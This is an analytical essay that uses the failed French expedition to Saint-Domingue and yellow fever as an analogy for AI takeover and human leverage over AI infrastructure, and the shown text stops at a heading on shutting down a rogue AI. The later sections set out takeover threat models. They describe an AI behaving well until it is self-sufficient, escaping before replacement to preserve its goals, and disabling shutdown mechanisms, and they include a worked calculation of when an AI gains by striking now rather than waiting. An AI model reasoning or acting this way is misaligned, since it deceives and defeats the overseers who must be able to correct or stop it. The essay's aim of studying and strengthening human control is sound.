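Many writers dislike the claim that yellow fever decided the war because it seems to take the victory away from the Haitians. History News Network's *Overturning Five Myths of the Haitian Revolution* (2021), an extract from a Washington Post article, lists the claim that mosquitoes defeated Napoleon's army as a myth. It cites the historian David Bell, who wrote that the epidemic "allowed black forces to drive it out". The article instead credits the Haitian forces, who it says waited for the rainy season to fight, pushed the French into the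 hot and humid towns, withdrew to the cooler mountains and finally beat the French on the battlefield.

The two sides are closer than the word "myth" suggests. Bell also credits the black forces with driving the French out. Waiting for the rains, or pushing an enemy into the towns, would have been poor tactics without yellow fever.

History News Network also makes the Haitian strategy look neater than it was, since Louverture and Dessalines fought their big battles before the rains and submitted as the fever season began. *Failure to Plan* (Turner and Sapp, 2023) similarly claims that Louverture used his medical knowledge to confine the French to disease-prone ports, but the defenders had tried to burn several of those ports. The bands that kept fighting through the summer of 1802 are better evidence of what the Haitians contributed, because they mattered whether or not anyone had planned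 to use the epidemic.

In *An Unthinkable History*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gives a deeper reason to distrust accounts that leave out the rebels. He quotes a colonist named La Barre, who assured his wife in 1790 that a slave revolt was impossible and that he slept with his doors and windows open. A plantation manager wrote that he did not fear a rising unless whites stirred one up. Planters prepared for individual acts of resistance or a sudden riot, but nobody planned for a general revolt. Most whites assumed that enslaved Africans could not imagine freedom, let alone work out how to win it. The revolution was therefore "unthinkable even as it happened", and people looked for explanations that fitted what they already believed.

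Yellow fever could easily serve as an explanation that lets someone accept that France lost without accepting that former slaves won. That is a reason to check whether an account that stresses the fever can also explain why the rebels fought on and why the colonial troops changed sides. The explanation may still be true, and the evidence that disease destroyed the French army is very strong.

Some of the earliest writers on the expedition gave several causes for its failure. According to von Grafenstein, Lemonnier-Delafosse, who had served in it, listed poor coordination of the fleet, ignorance of the black population, yellow fever and the renewed war with Britain. He also blamed the conduct of Leclerc and Rochambeau. He thought France should have negotiated with Louverture, the one man who could have pacified the colony, but that white Europeans were too proud and too contemptuous of him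 to do so. William Woodis Harvey, an English student who visited Haiti during King Christophe's reign, thought that the French underestimated their opponents and that Louverture's arrest had made them more formidable. These writers were biased. Von Grafenstein finds that the British and Haitian authors were strongly anti-French, while the French ones tended to blame particular people and decisions.

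McNeill denies being a "mosquito determinist". In his view, mosquitoes could affect these wars so much only because colonists had unintentionally built an economy that suited the insects, and because commanders such as Louverture and Bolívar had fought in ways that gave disease time to act.

This answers the charge of determinism well, but it only partly answers the complaint about the Haitians. The people in McNeill's explanation are mostly planters and generals. He does not discuss the bands that resisted in the summer of 1802 or the defections that October in his lecture. His very low estimate of French combat deaths also makes the fighting look less important than it was.

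Some admirers of McNeill's book go further than he does. A review on Not Even Past concludes that the agency of mosquitoes is as important as human agency, and E-International Relations' *Review* praises him for recovering the agency of the yellow fever and malaria pathogens. If "agency" only means having large effects, this is true but adds little. Mosquitoes had no aims, and, as a review in Connections points out, the same yellow fever that helped free Haiti had earlier protected the Spanish Empire against its rivals. A different concern, raised in Global Maritime History, is that McNeill comes close to treating people and nature as separate forces. In Saint-Domingue they were hard to separate, because the revolt affected how many soldiers caught the fever, which in turn affected how many people revolted.

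Girard gives yellow fever special weight but also insists on "human agency", which in his study of the navy mainly means the mistakes of French commanders. French incompetence and Haitian resistance are both human causes, so a historian can reject the idea that mosquitoes decided the war and still say little about the Haitians. *Yellow fever in the Haitian Revolution*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes to both Dubois and McNeill the more balanced view that the disease and the armed resistance of former slaves together made it impossible for France to restore its rule. A wiki is a weak source for what two historians think, but this view fits the evidence better than either cause alone. France could probably have survived the epidemic without the revolt, as Britain did in St Lucia, and it could probably have contained the revolt for some years without the epidemic.

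### How yellow fever stopped protecting anyone

An army can remove its enemy's advantage in immunity by immunising its own men. George Washington did this against smallpox during the American Revolution. Most of his soldiers had grown up in the countryside and had never had the disease, so epidemics broke out whenever they gathered in camps. He ordered recruits to undergo variolation, in which a doctor rubs live smallpox material into a small cut. This killed one or two men in a hundred and made the rest immune. Neither Leclerc nor the British in Saint-Domingue could immunise their troops against yellow fever.

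They could not even prevent infection, because nobody knew how it spread. As late as 1864 Luke Blackburn, a Confederate doctor internationally respected for his work on yellow fever, filled trunks with the soiled clothes of patients in Bermuda, planning to have the clothes distributed in northern cities to start an epidemic. Turner explains that this could not have worked because clothing does not transmit yellow fever.

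American army doctors in Cuba proved in 1900 that mosquitoes carry yellow fever, as the Cuban physician Carlos Finlay had proposed nearly twenty years before. The American occupation authorities then set about eliminating the mosquitoes' breeding places in Havana, and within about a year the city was free of the disease. The discovery came too late to help the Spanish army, which had left Cuba shortly before.

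The United States used the same methods in the Panama Canal Zone. In *Roundtable*, his introduction to reviews of *Mosquito Empires*, Hamblin (2011) cites the historian Sutter's argument that American practices there had created much of the danger the scientists were trying to control. Geggus cites an observer in New Orleans in 1905 who noticed that cases became fewer and milder as the city gradually got rid of its mosquitoes.

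The yellow fever vaccine that Max Theiler and his colleagues developed in New York in the 1930s removed residents' remaining advantage. A vaccinated soldier has much the same protection as someone who caught the disease as a child. An army no longer has to avoid the ports, finish its campaign before summer, or lose half its men before the survivors are immune.

Control programmes reduced the mosquito's range in the Americas between the 1930s and the 1970s, but it has since regained some of it, including Florida and the Gulf Coast of the United States. McNeill wrote at the end of *Mosquito Empires* that yellow fever would no longer be a governing factor in history. Global Maritime History found this confidence odd in a book so open about its uncertainties. In his later lecture, McNeill allowed that a return was at least theoretically possible.

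Large yellow fever epidemics among civilians are still possible, as in Angola in 2015–16. But an epidemic would no longer favour a country's defenders simply because they lived there. An invading army could vaccinate every soldier before leaving home, while a poor country might have many people who had neither had the disease nor been vaccinated.

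## What would count as an environment hostile to AI

Yellow fever protected Saint-Domingue only while European armies could not make their soldiers immune. AI systems cannot catch a disease, so protection from an AI takeover would have to come from some other weakness. The obvious one is their reliance on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Whether this reliance could protect people as the fever protected the Haitians depends on who would suffer if the supplies stopped, and on whether anyone would have to act to stop them.

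### Conquest as evidence

Most of the invaders cited in the debate about AI takeover won. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three conquests in which a small European force defeated far larger societies within a few years. He was arguing against the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he wrote the post because he kept encountering a "simplistic model" of military takeover.

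The conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo doubts that this explains everything. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons and training to 500 local warriors and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience with strategy and diplomacy. They won although they knew little about the places they attacked and often fought each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need any new physical weapon, only better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

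The table sets his three conquests beside the Leclerc expedition.

| Campaign | Invader's own men | Local allies | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at the landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final assault | Smallpox killed many on all sides | Took the Aztec capital |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some of the Inca generals | An epidemic had already struck the Incas | Spain controlled the region by 1572 |
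| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Crucial, according to Kokotajlo | No part in the result | Took strategic ports |
| Leclerc and Rochambeau, 1802–03 | 44,000 or more | 12,000 paid colonial troops in August 1802, until that autumn's desertions | Yellow fever killed mainly the French | Lost the colony |

Three successes show that such conquests can happen, but to estimate how often they do, we also need to count the failures. Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that all three came from one small region and period, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failed attempts. He also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar third case, then went looking and found Afonso. This is a weak test because he was looking for a success. The Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single empire to capture.

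*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written, by its own account, with extensive help from AI, has a much longer list that includes the Normans in England and the British in Australia. Its author looked for cases where something similar had gone badly, so the length of the list is weak evidence about the odds.

Kokotajlo claims only that small forces occasionally win, so the Leclerc expedition does not refute him. But the expedition was a large, well-equipped invader that lost, so it can help show what stops one. It also changes how the American conquests look, because differences in immunity helped the invader in Mexico just as they hurt the invader in Saint-Domingue. Most Spaniards had presumably been exposed to smallpox in childhood, and most Aztecs had not.

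The main dispute about Kokotajlo's post is how much disease mattered. After Matthew Barnett and others objected that he had neglected it, he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he later read three history books and withdrew the limit. Afonso is his best evidence, since no epidemic helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted ports, and Leclerc also took his ports within weeks. The French lost because they tried to hold the interior as well.

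Whether a hostile environment matters also depends on how easy a takeover would otherwise be. Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover were that easy, one more obstacle would change little. If it were difficult, an AI would have to weigh the chance of failing, and a condition that made failure more likely could deter an attempt even without guaranteeing defeat.

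### The hopeful argument in five premises

The hopeful argument is that AI would be fighting in an environment as hostile to it as Saint-Domingue was to the French. It needs five premises:

1. AI depends on electricity, chips and human labour.
2. Losing these would hurt AI more than it hurt people.
3. The harm would come without people having to agree and act.
4. AI could not end its dependence before the conflict was decided.
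5. People would be able and willing to take advantage of the harm.

Premises 2 and 3 only apply the definition of a hostile environment. Premise 5 is consistent with premise 3, though the two may seem to conflict. Defeating the French in Saint-Domingue took both the fever, which killed soldiers without anyone's orders, and Dessalines's army, which drove out the survivors.

An argument with five premises can be weak even if each one is likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. People might still win if a premise failed, but they would have to do more of the fighting themselves.

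Premise 1 is true today. Premise 4 depends on how soon AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep itself powered, repaired and supplied with chips without human labour. Premises 2 and 3 are doubtful even if AI stays dependent on human labour for a long time.

### Who would suffer without power?

A power cut would also harm people, whereas most residents of Le Cap were immune to yellow fever. People need electricity to pump water, store food and run hospitals. According to the essay *Defeatism as disempowerment*, cyberattacks on infrastructure have already caused blackouts and delayed hospital treatment, and patients have died as a result.

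In the first few days, a blackout would still hurt AI more, because a data centre stops computing when its backup power runs out, while most healthy people can manage for a while without electricity. After that, people would fare worse by comparison. Patients who died during the blackout would be gone for good, like the French soldiers who died of yellow fever, but a computer without power keeps its stored data, and the AI on it can run again once the power returns.

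So a blackout mainly gives people time to find the AI's copies and delete or secure them. If they failed, the blackout would have set the AI back only temporarily, despite causing people permanent losses.

Narrower measures do better:

| Measure | Effect on AI | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting all power in a region | Stops most computing there once backup power runs out | Endangers water, food and medical care |
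| Cutting power to data centres only | Stops the AI inside them, but not copies elsewhere | Interrupts whatever else those data centres run |
| Stopping the supply of new chips | Slows growth, while existing chips keep working | Raises costs, with little immediate danger |
| Refusing to repair the AI's machines | Causes failures one by one | Small, unless people use the same machines |
| Releasing malicious software | Could damage systems that share a flaw | Could damage people's own computers through the same flaw |

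Cutting power to data centres comes closest to satisfying premise 2, because it acts quickly and leaves homes with power. But it works only if most of the AI is in buildings that people can identify. It also becomes more harmful to people as hospitals, banks and water companies move more of their work into the same buildings. Premise 2 could therefore be true now and false in ten years, even if AI remains just as dependent on electricity.

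### Who would have to act?

Somebody has to decide on every measure in the table, whereas yellow fever spread without anyone deciding that it should. The measures are more like the burning of Saint-Domingue's coastal towns in February 1802. The burning destroyed shelter and supplies that the defenders' own people also needed. It depended on orders that the French could intercept and generals could ignore, so much of the coast survived. The fever killed French soldiers even at Les Cayes, in the district that Laplume had surrendered.

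Cutting the power to an AI could fail for similar reasons. The AI might interfere with messages or act before officials did. Some companies and governments might prefer to keep their systems running because they doubted the danger or hoped others would bear the losses from a shutdown. If one country turned off its data centres, copies in another could carry on.

Officials would also have to decide before they were sure. Suppose that they think a takeover is under way with probability *p*, and that a cut would stop it with probability *q*. The cut would kill *C* people, and a successful takeover would kill *L*. Cutting the power then reduces the expected number of deaths if

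*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a takeover would kill a million people and cutting power has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. If a regional blackout would kill 100,000, officials should order it only if they think the chance of a takeover is above 20 per cent. If cutting power only to data centres would kill 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and permanently losing control might be worse than any number of deaths can express, which would justify acting earlier. But in general, the more a measure hurts people, the more evidence officials will want before using it, and the more time the AI will have to prepare.

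People could reduce this problem by deciding in advance, for example by designing a data centre to shut down automatically unless its human operators regularly renewed their permission. People would still have to agree on the system beforehand, pay for the interruptions it caused and prevent the AI from disabling it.

One kind of harm to an AI would need no agreement. If an AI killed or drove away the people who maintain power stations, the stations would eventually fail and the AI would lose power, unless it had replaced the workers. This is the closest counterpart to yellow fever, since it would follow from the conflict itself. But it would come too late for the people already killed, so it could protect them only by deterring an AI that understood the consequences. It would not protect anyone from an AI that kept the workers at their jobs.

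### An AI that never has to invade

Leclerc's soldiers were vulnerable to yellow fever because they came from somewhere else. Matthew Barnett, who made the objection about disease, argues in *Against most AI risk analogies* that AIs will be "born directly into our society" rather than arriving like aliens. He expects companies to train them on human culture, shape them for human jobs, and inspect and select them.

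Barnett finds this picture more reassuring than the usual comparisons, although he stresses that plenty could still go wrong. But it is a problem for the hopeful argument, because an AI that already helps run the grid, the hospitals and the banks would not have to arrive from outside and survive a hostile environment, as Napoleon's army did. People who wanted to remove it would have to damage systems they use every day.

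In August 1802, Leclerc could not deport the black generals because he needed them to put down revolts. A government that used AI to defend its computer networks might find it equally hard to do without the system it had begun to suspect.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives several examples of newcomers who gained power after someone let them in. In 1644 a Chinese general, Wu Sangui, opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces so they could help him defeat a rebel army. The Manchus then took the throne. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up with an army and the right to collect taxes in India. The essay also describes how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. Altman had human supporters with money and careers at stake, so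 this is only a partial comparison with AI. It does show that the authority to remove someone is of little use if too many people depend on him.

People might not even realise they needed to act. The computer worm Stuxnet sent false readings to monitoring systems while it damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. There may also never be a single attack that gives officials an obvious reason to cut the power. *Defeatism as disempowerment* describes a gradual loss of control that could happen without anyone wanting it. Companies and governments automate to keep up with their rivals, and people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer understand or correct the systems that make them.

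An AI inside the infrastructure would still need people to replace transformers and make chips. But it could use money, persuasion or threats to keep them doing so, or hire people to rent servers on its behalf. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might look like one group of humans with AI advisers fighting another without them, with the advisers effectively in charge by the end. Cortés's army at the final assault was about 99 per cent Mexican, so Spain later ruled most of the people who had won his war for him.

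Depending on people would constrain an AI more if it wanted to get rid of them than if it wanted to control them. The French similarly needed the cultivators, because the colony could produce no sugar without them, but in 1802 the refusal of so many cultivators to cooperate is what protected them.

### Disease as a danger to people only

Disease could also work against people. No human illness affects a computer, so an epidemic would directly harm only the human side. AI's advantage would be more complete than the one residents of Saint-Domingue had over the French, since a few of those residents must have been non-immune. Whether natural or deliberate, an epidemic would spread without further orders once it had begun, so it would meet the tests of selectivity and automatic harm better than any power cut.

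If an epidemic left enough of the people who operate power stations and repair networks ill or dead, the machines that AI runs on would begin to fail. Until AI could manage without human workers, an epidemic would therefore harm people first and AI later. A blackout would also eventually harm both, but it would affect AI first.

This indirect harm restrains only an invader that cannot replace the people it loses. Leclerc could propose killing much of Saint-Domingue's population because he expected to replace the dead with new captives from Africa. An AI with enough robots would likewise have one less reason to keep people healthy.

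People can defend themselves against disease with quarantine and vaccines, but these take organisation and time, and an AI with influence over hospitals or communications might be able to interfere with them. In an epidemic, AI would have the advantage that the defenders had in 1802, and people would have to adapt.

### Colonizers or rebels

Barnett objects to arguing about AI by analogy because people choose the analogy that suits them. One researcher has compared training AI to raising a chimpanzee or a lion cub, which may attack its owner when it grows up, and Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The same objection applies to Saint-Domingue, which an optimist could pick because the invader lost, much as a pessimist picks Cortés because he won. A commenter on Barnett's post replies that Barnett's own forecast, which he calls a "straightforward extrapolation" of current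 trends, also rests on informal judgement, and that an analogy at least makes the reasoning visible. Both have a point. The history helps to find questions, such as whether a harm is selective, but answering them for AI requires facts about power stations and chips.

Analogies can also rely on bad history. A commenter on *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that an AI might pretend to be superintelligent, just as Cortés pretended to be a god. According to Kokotajlo, most historians now think few Aztecs seriously thought he was a god.

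*Defeatism as disempowerment* rejects a more specific comparison, between people facing AI and Native Americans facing European settlers. It argues that people are building AI and can still change it, while Native peoples had no say in what the colonizers wanted. It also warns that the comparison makes people feel doomed, so that they put less pressure on governments to act. The difference is real and is a good reason to think about AI before any conflict starts. But the essay goes too far in treating the outcome of colonization as fixed. Cortés needed tens of thousands of local allies who could have refused to join him, and in Saint-Domingue the colonizers lost. Building something also doesn't guarantee control over it, since French planters had built the plantation society that destroyed them.

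Other writers instead compare AI to the enslaved. The comparison is as old as the word "robot". The Conversation's *AI slaves* explains that the word comes from the Czech for forced labour and that Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1921 play *R.U.R.* His robots rise against their human masters. *You’ve all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024) reports a speech in which the novelist Martha Wells quotes the writer Ann Leckie, who calls the AI takeover "essentially a slave revolt story" that makes the slaves into villains. Kanta Dihal's academic study *Enslaved Minds* raises the possibility that intelligent machines would be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were.

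All of this depends on whether an AI has experiences or interests, so that people could wrong it. The people of Saint-Domingue certainly did, and their right to resist did not depend on how useful or dangerous they were. Whether an AI does is an open question, and the popularity of slave-revolt stories is not evidence either way.

An opinion piece in Salon (2025) cites the Haitian Revolution as a precedent for extending rights to AI. It suggests that AI may be a new form of sentient life and that people could ally with it against a wealthy technological elite. The precedent is weaker than the piece implies, because the commissioners who abolished slavery in 1793 badly needed soldiers, and a change of moral outlook was at most part of their reason. The proposed rights include letting AI write its own code and reproduce. There may be a moral case for some of these rights if AI has interests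 of its own. But an AI free to copy itself would be much harder to shut down, and people would be giving up part of their advantage before they knew whether they needed it.

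## How long AI will depend on infrastructure that people run

AI's dependence on people could help them in a conflict only if AI needs what they supply, it still needs it when the conflict is decided, and people can and will exploit that need. These are premises 1, 4 and 5 of the hopeful argument. Vaccination ended yellow fever's usefulness as a defence, and robots could likewise end AI's dependence on people. It is easy to show that AI depends on people now, but how long it will do so is far less certain, and people might fail to use that dependence while it lasts.

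### What a frontier model needs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026 in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

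These figures leave out cooling and other overheads. To cover these at peak, Epoch AI normally adds about 20 per cent for large cloud companies such as Amazon and 40 per cent for others, so New Carlisle would need roughly 1,240 megawatts in all. About four in five of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the top three could easily be in a different order.

The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The five largest planned sites would together draw about eleven times as much power as San Diego.

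Giant AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images and building permits, and sometimes estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts, which may add up to a lot of computing. Running one copy of a trained model also takes far less hardware than training it did. A list of the giant sites is therefore a better guide to where companies can train the next model than to everywhere an existing one could run.

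All this equipment needs people to run and repair it, and other people to supply them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is an interview in which she gives this figure while debating the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She would like someone to map the whole chain, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and count the workers.

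Chip production is the most concentrated part of the chain. Google and other companies design their own AI chips, but Cotra calls the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC the bottleneck in making them. Much of what its workers know may not be written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after particular machines and know which settings prevent which faults. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, though he admits he doesn't know the industry well.

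An AI cut off from TSMC would be like Leclerc's army without reinforcements, but it would shrink much more slowly. If 10 per cent of its remaining chips failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. At 30 per cent, half would be left after almost two years. These failure rates are invented, but at either of them the AI would have time to look for another supplier. It would need electricity, cooling and repairs much sooner than new chips.

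### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two large data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Another drone struck close to a large AWS data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were apparently the first deliberate air attacks on data centres.

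An Iranian news agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to reveal how the site supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military does use AWS, partly to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Kahn found no evidence on whether the strikes interrupted that work.

Repairs took far longer than the several hours AWS first estimated. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS then raised its estimate to at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power supply and make sure its staff would be safe. In April a second group of data centres in Bahrain failed. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that by September AWS could not restore access to its Bahrain operation or to one of its three zones in the Emirates.

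This is strong evidence for premise 1. One of the world's richest companies had spare parts, engineers and help from two governments, and still could not finish the repairs in six months. An AI that had to make such repairs without people would have done much worse.

The strikes also show that damage to a data centre can be permanent. A power cut leaves stored data intact, but *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS customers permanently lost some of their data.

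However, most customers in Bahrain lost little, because they had moved their work to other regions between the first strike and the second failure. Others recovered from backups. An AI with copies in several countries could survive the loss of a site in the same way. It would still need data centres, but it wouldn't depend on any particular one.

In response to the strikes, the Emirates are also reconsidering the design of a major AI project, and may spread it over several places or put parts of it underground. That would be a sensible defense against Iranian drones, but it would also make the project harder to shut down from outside, so the people responsible for it would need a dependable way to switch it off from within.

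### When could AI manage without people?

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, because people could not agree on what counted as "artificial general intelligence". Her test is whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on and replace worn-out machines, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new data centres. She thinks AI could reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

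Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. The two forecasts average to a 25 to 30 per cent chance within ten years. These are only two people's forecasts, but when two informed people disagree this much, nobody should plan on either date alone.

They disagree mainly about how quickly intelligence turns into physical work. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages in any industry:

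| Stage | What would happen to output |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines could still produce something |
| Parity | Removing the machines would do more harm than removing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output |

Farming has not reached even the first stage. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably fall by more than 90 per cent, but they would fall to zero without people, because the machines would stand idle. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She argues that the resulting AI could learn physical skills from much less data, so automating the production of chips and power would mostly require enough robots and the time to install them.

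Lee, who has written about robots for years, thinks that last step would take much longer. His favourite example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. Six years ago the robots seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance and low profits held it back. Self-driving cars also took years to go from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them.

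Humanoid robots can already walk and dance, but their hands are the bigger problem. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors even to collect the data a robot might learn this skill from. Robots could use different senses instead, just as self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by using lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Cotra thinks the robots' software is probably holding them back more than their bodies are. If she is right, better AI would improve robots that factories are already making.

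Lee also stresses how long a robot lasts. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week is of little use. Cotra puts current production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. To show how much a robot's lifespan matters, the table gives the years of production needed to have a given number of working robots, assuming that factories make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year after that.

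| Robots needed | If they never wear out | If each lasts a year | If each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| 10 million | 10 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 100 million | 14 years | 15 years | 20 years |

Cotra's figure of ten years is possible if AI needs about ten million robots that last a year or more, the robots are good enough, and production doubles every year. Lee has in mind between 100 million and a billion robots, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to build once there is a satisfactory prototype. If each robot lasted only a week, an AI that needed 100 million at a time would have to build more than five billion a year. Companies would hire people instead long before production reached that level.

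The missing knowledge in the chip factories is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Cotra expects companies to train AI on what the Taiwanese experts do, because that would be profitable, and thinks an intelligent enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that it would be profitable. He says most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already, so replacing the remaining staff would save some wages without making the machines run faster. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that a shortage of trained staff has made it hard to build chip factories in the United States. If that shortage limits how many factories companies can open, automation would be worth much more than the wages it saves.

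AI might also stop depending on people without humanoid robots. Cotra does not rule out that a very intelligent AI could invent tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks this might require decades of work on a new kind of technology. There is little evidence for either view, so the possibility mostly adds uncertainty to forecasts based on robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, explains that he used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce its factories and machines if labour were free. His estimate assumes that machines can already do all the work, so it is little help in predicting when AI will become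 self-sufficient. But if he is right, the period between the first AI that can barely manage without people and one with a large industry of its own would be short.

Lee's examples seem the better guide to complete self-sufficiency. Every mine, power line and factory has awkward jobs that come up rarely, and an AI that must do without people has to master all of them. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years once the technology existed. That is a fair reply about speed, because a chip factory doesn't need to win over the public as a delivery robot does. Ten years still looks optimistic for the whole chain, but it looks much more realistic for most of it, and an AI attempting a takeover might not need the rest.

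### How many people would an AI need?

An AI that tried to control people rather than kill them would need only enough of them to keep its infrastructure running. Cotra therefore wants to know whether AI depends on a million people, 10,000 or 1,000. If it depends on only hundreds or thousands, she argues, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to run it.

If one person in 10,000 were willing to work for an AI, it would have about 800,000 volunteers worldwide. That could be enough for an AI that needed 100,000 workers, if the volunteers had the right skills or could learn them. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to persuade or force a large number of other people, and many could refuse.

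AI may come to depend less on workers' skills. In their interview, Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it. But people already take instructions from software in some jobs, and a worker might not know that the AI giving the instructions had escaped human control.

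Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to keep AI's infrastructure running if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks AI would need far more people, because the difficult jobs are scattered around the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person, for example, somebody has to be in Chile. He also expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised robots with people who do the last 1 per cent of the work.

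If people do only the last 1 per cent of the work, they could have a lot of power or very little. If no chip can leave the factory without that work, a strike by 1,000 workers could stop production. But an AI could also pay, watch or threaten 1,000 workers more easily than ten million. In 1802 the French needed hundreds of thousands of cultivators, too many for any army to supervise.

### Who gains from waiting

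In 1802 time favoured the defenders, because every week brought the fever season closer, but now it may favour AI, the possible invader. Companies want cheaper chips, power and labour, so they are already trying to automate the work that AI depends on. An AI that wanted to escape human control could behave well until that work was automated.

Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. They would not need to conspire, because each company would save money or grow faster by replacing some of its workers, and none would have much reason to preserve humanity's ability to go on strike against AI.

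The argument that an AI could wait also comes up in the debate about extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for AI to wipe out humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would have as much time as it liked, and could turn some people against others, as governments have done in past genocides.

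Both could be right, because killing everyone in a single attack might be very hard, yet an AI might manage it over many years once nobody could stop it. But people would have lost control before the killing began, so Vermeer's conclusion about extinction is little evidence of how hard it would be for an AI to take control.

But an AI might be unable to wait for that control. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* points out that its developers would normally build a successor, which might not share its goals. The older AI could secretly try to shape the successor's goals, but it would face the same unsolved problem as human researchers, who do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend. It might therefore decide to escape before it was replaced.

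Whether an AI does better to try to take over now or wait depends on how much its chances would improve and how likely its developers are to catch or replace it in the meantime. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now, and would have a 20 per cent chance in a year because it would need fewer people by then. If there is a 30 per cent chance that its developers will catch or replace it during the year, waiting gives it a chance of 0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent, so it does better to wait. If that risk is 60 per cent, waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance, so it does better to act now.

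Developers can therefore make waiting less attractive by testing their models more thoroughly and replacing them often. This might provoke an AI that would otherwise have waited to attempt a takeover early. But an early attempt would be better for people than a later one, because AI would still need millions of them. Cotra adds that an AI trying to take over soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for.

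Time can also help people, if they use it to agree on who may order a shutdown and to practise carrying one out. If they do not, premise 4 could be true and a long period of dependence still would not help them.

### Could people shut down a rogue AI?

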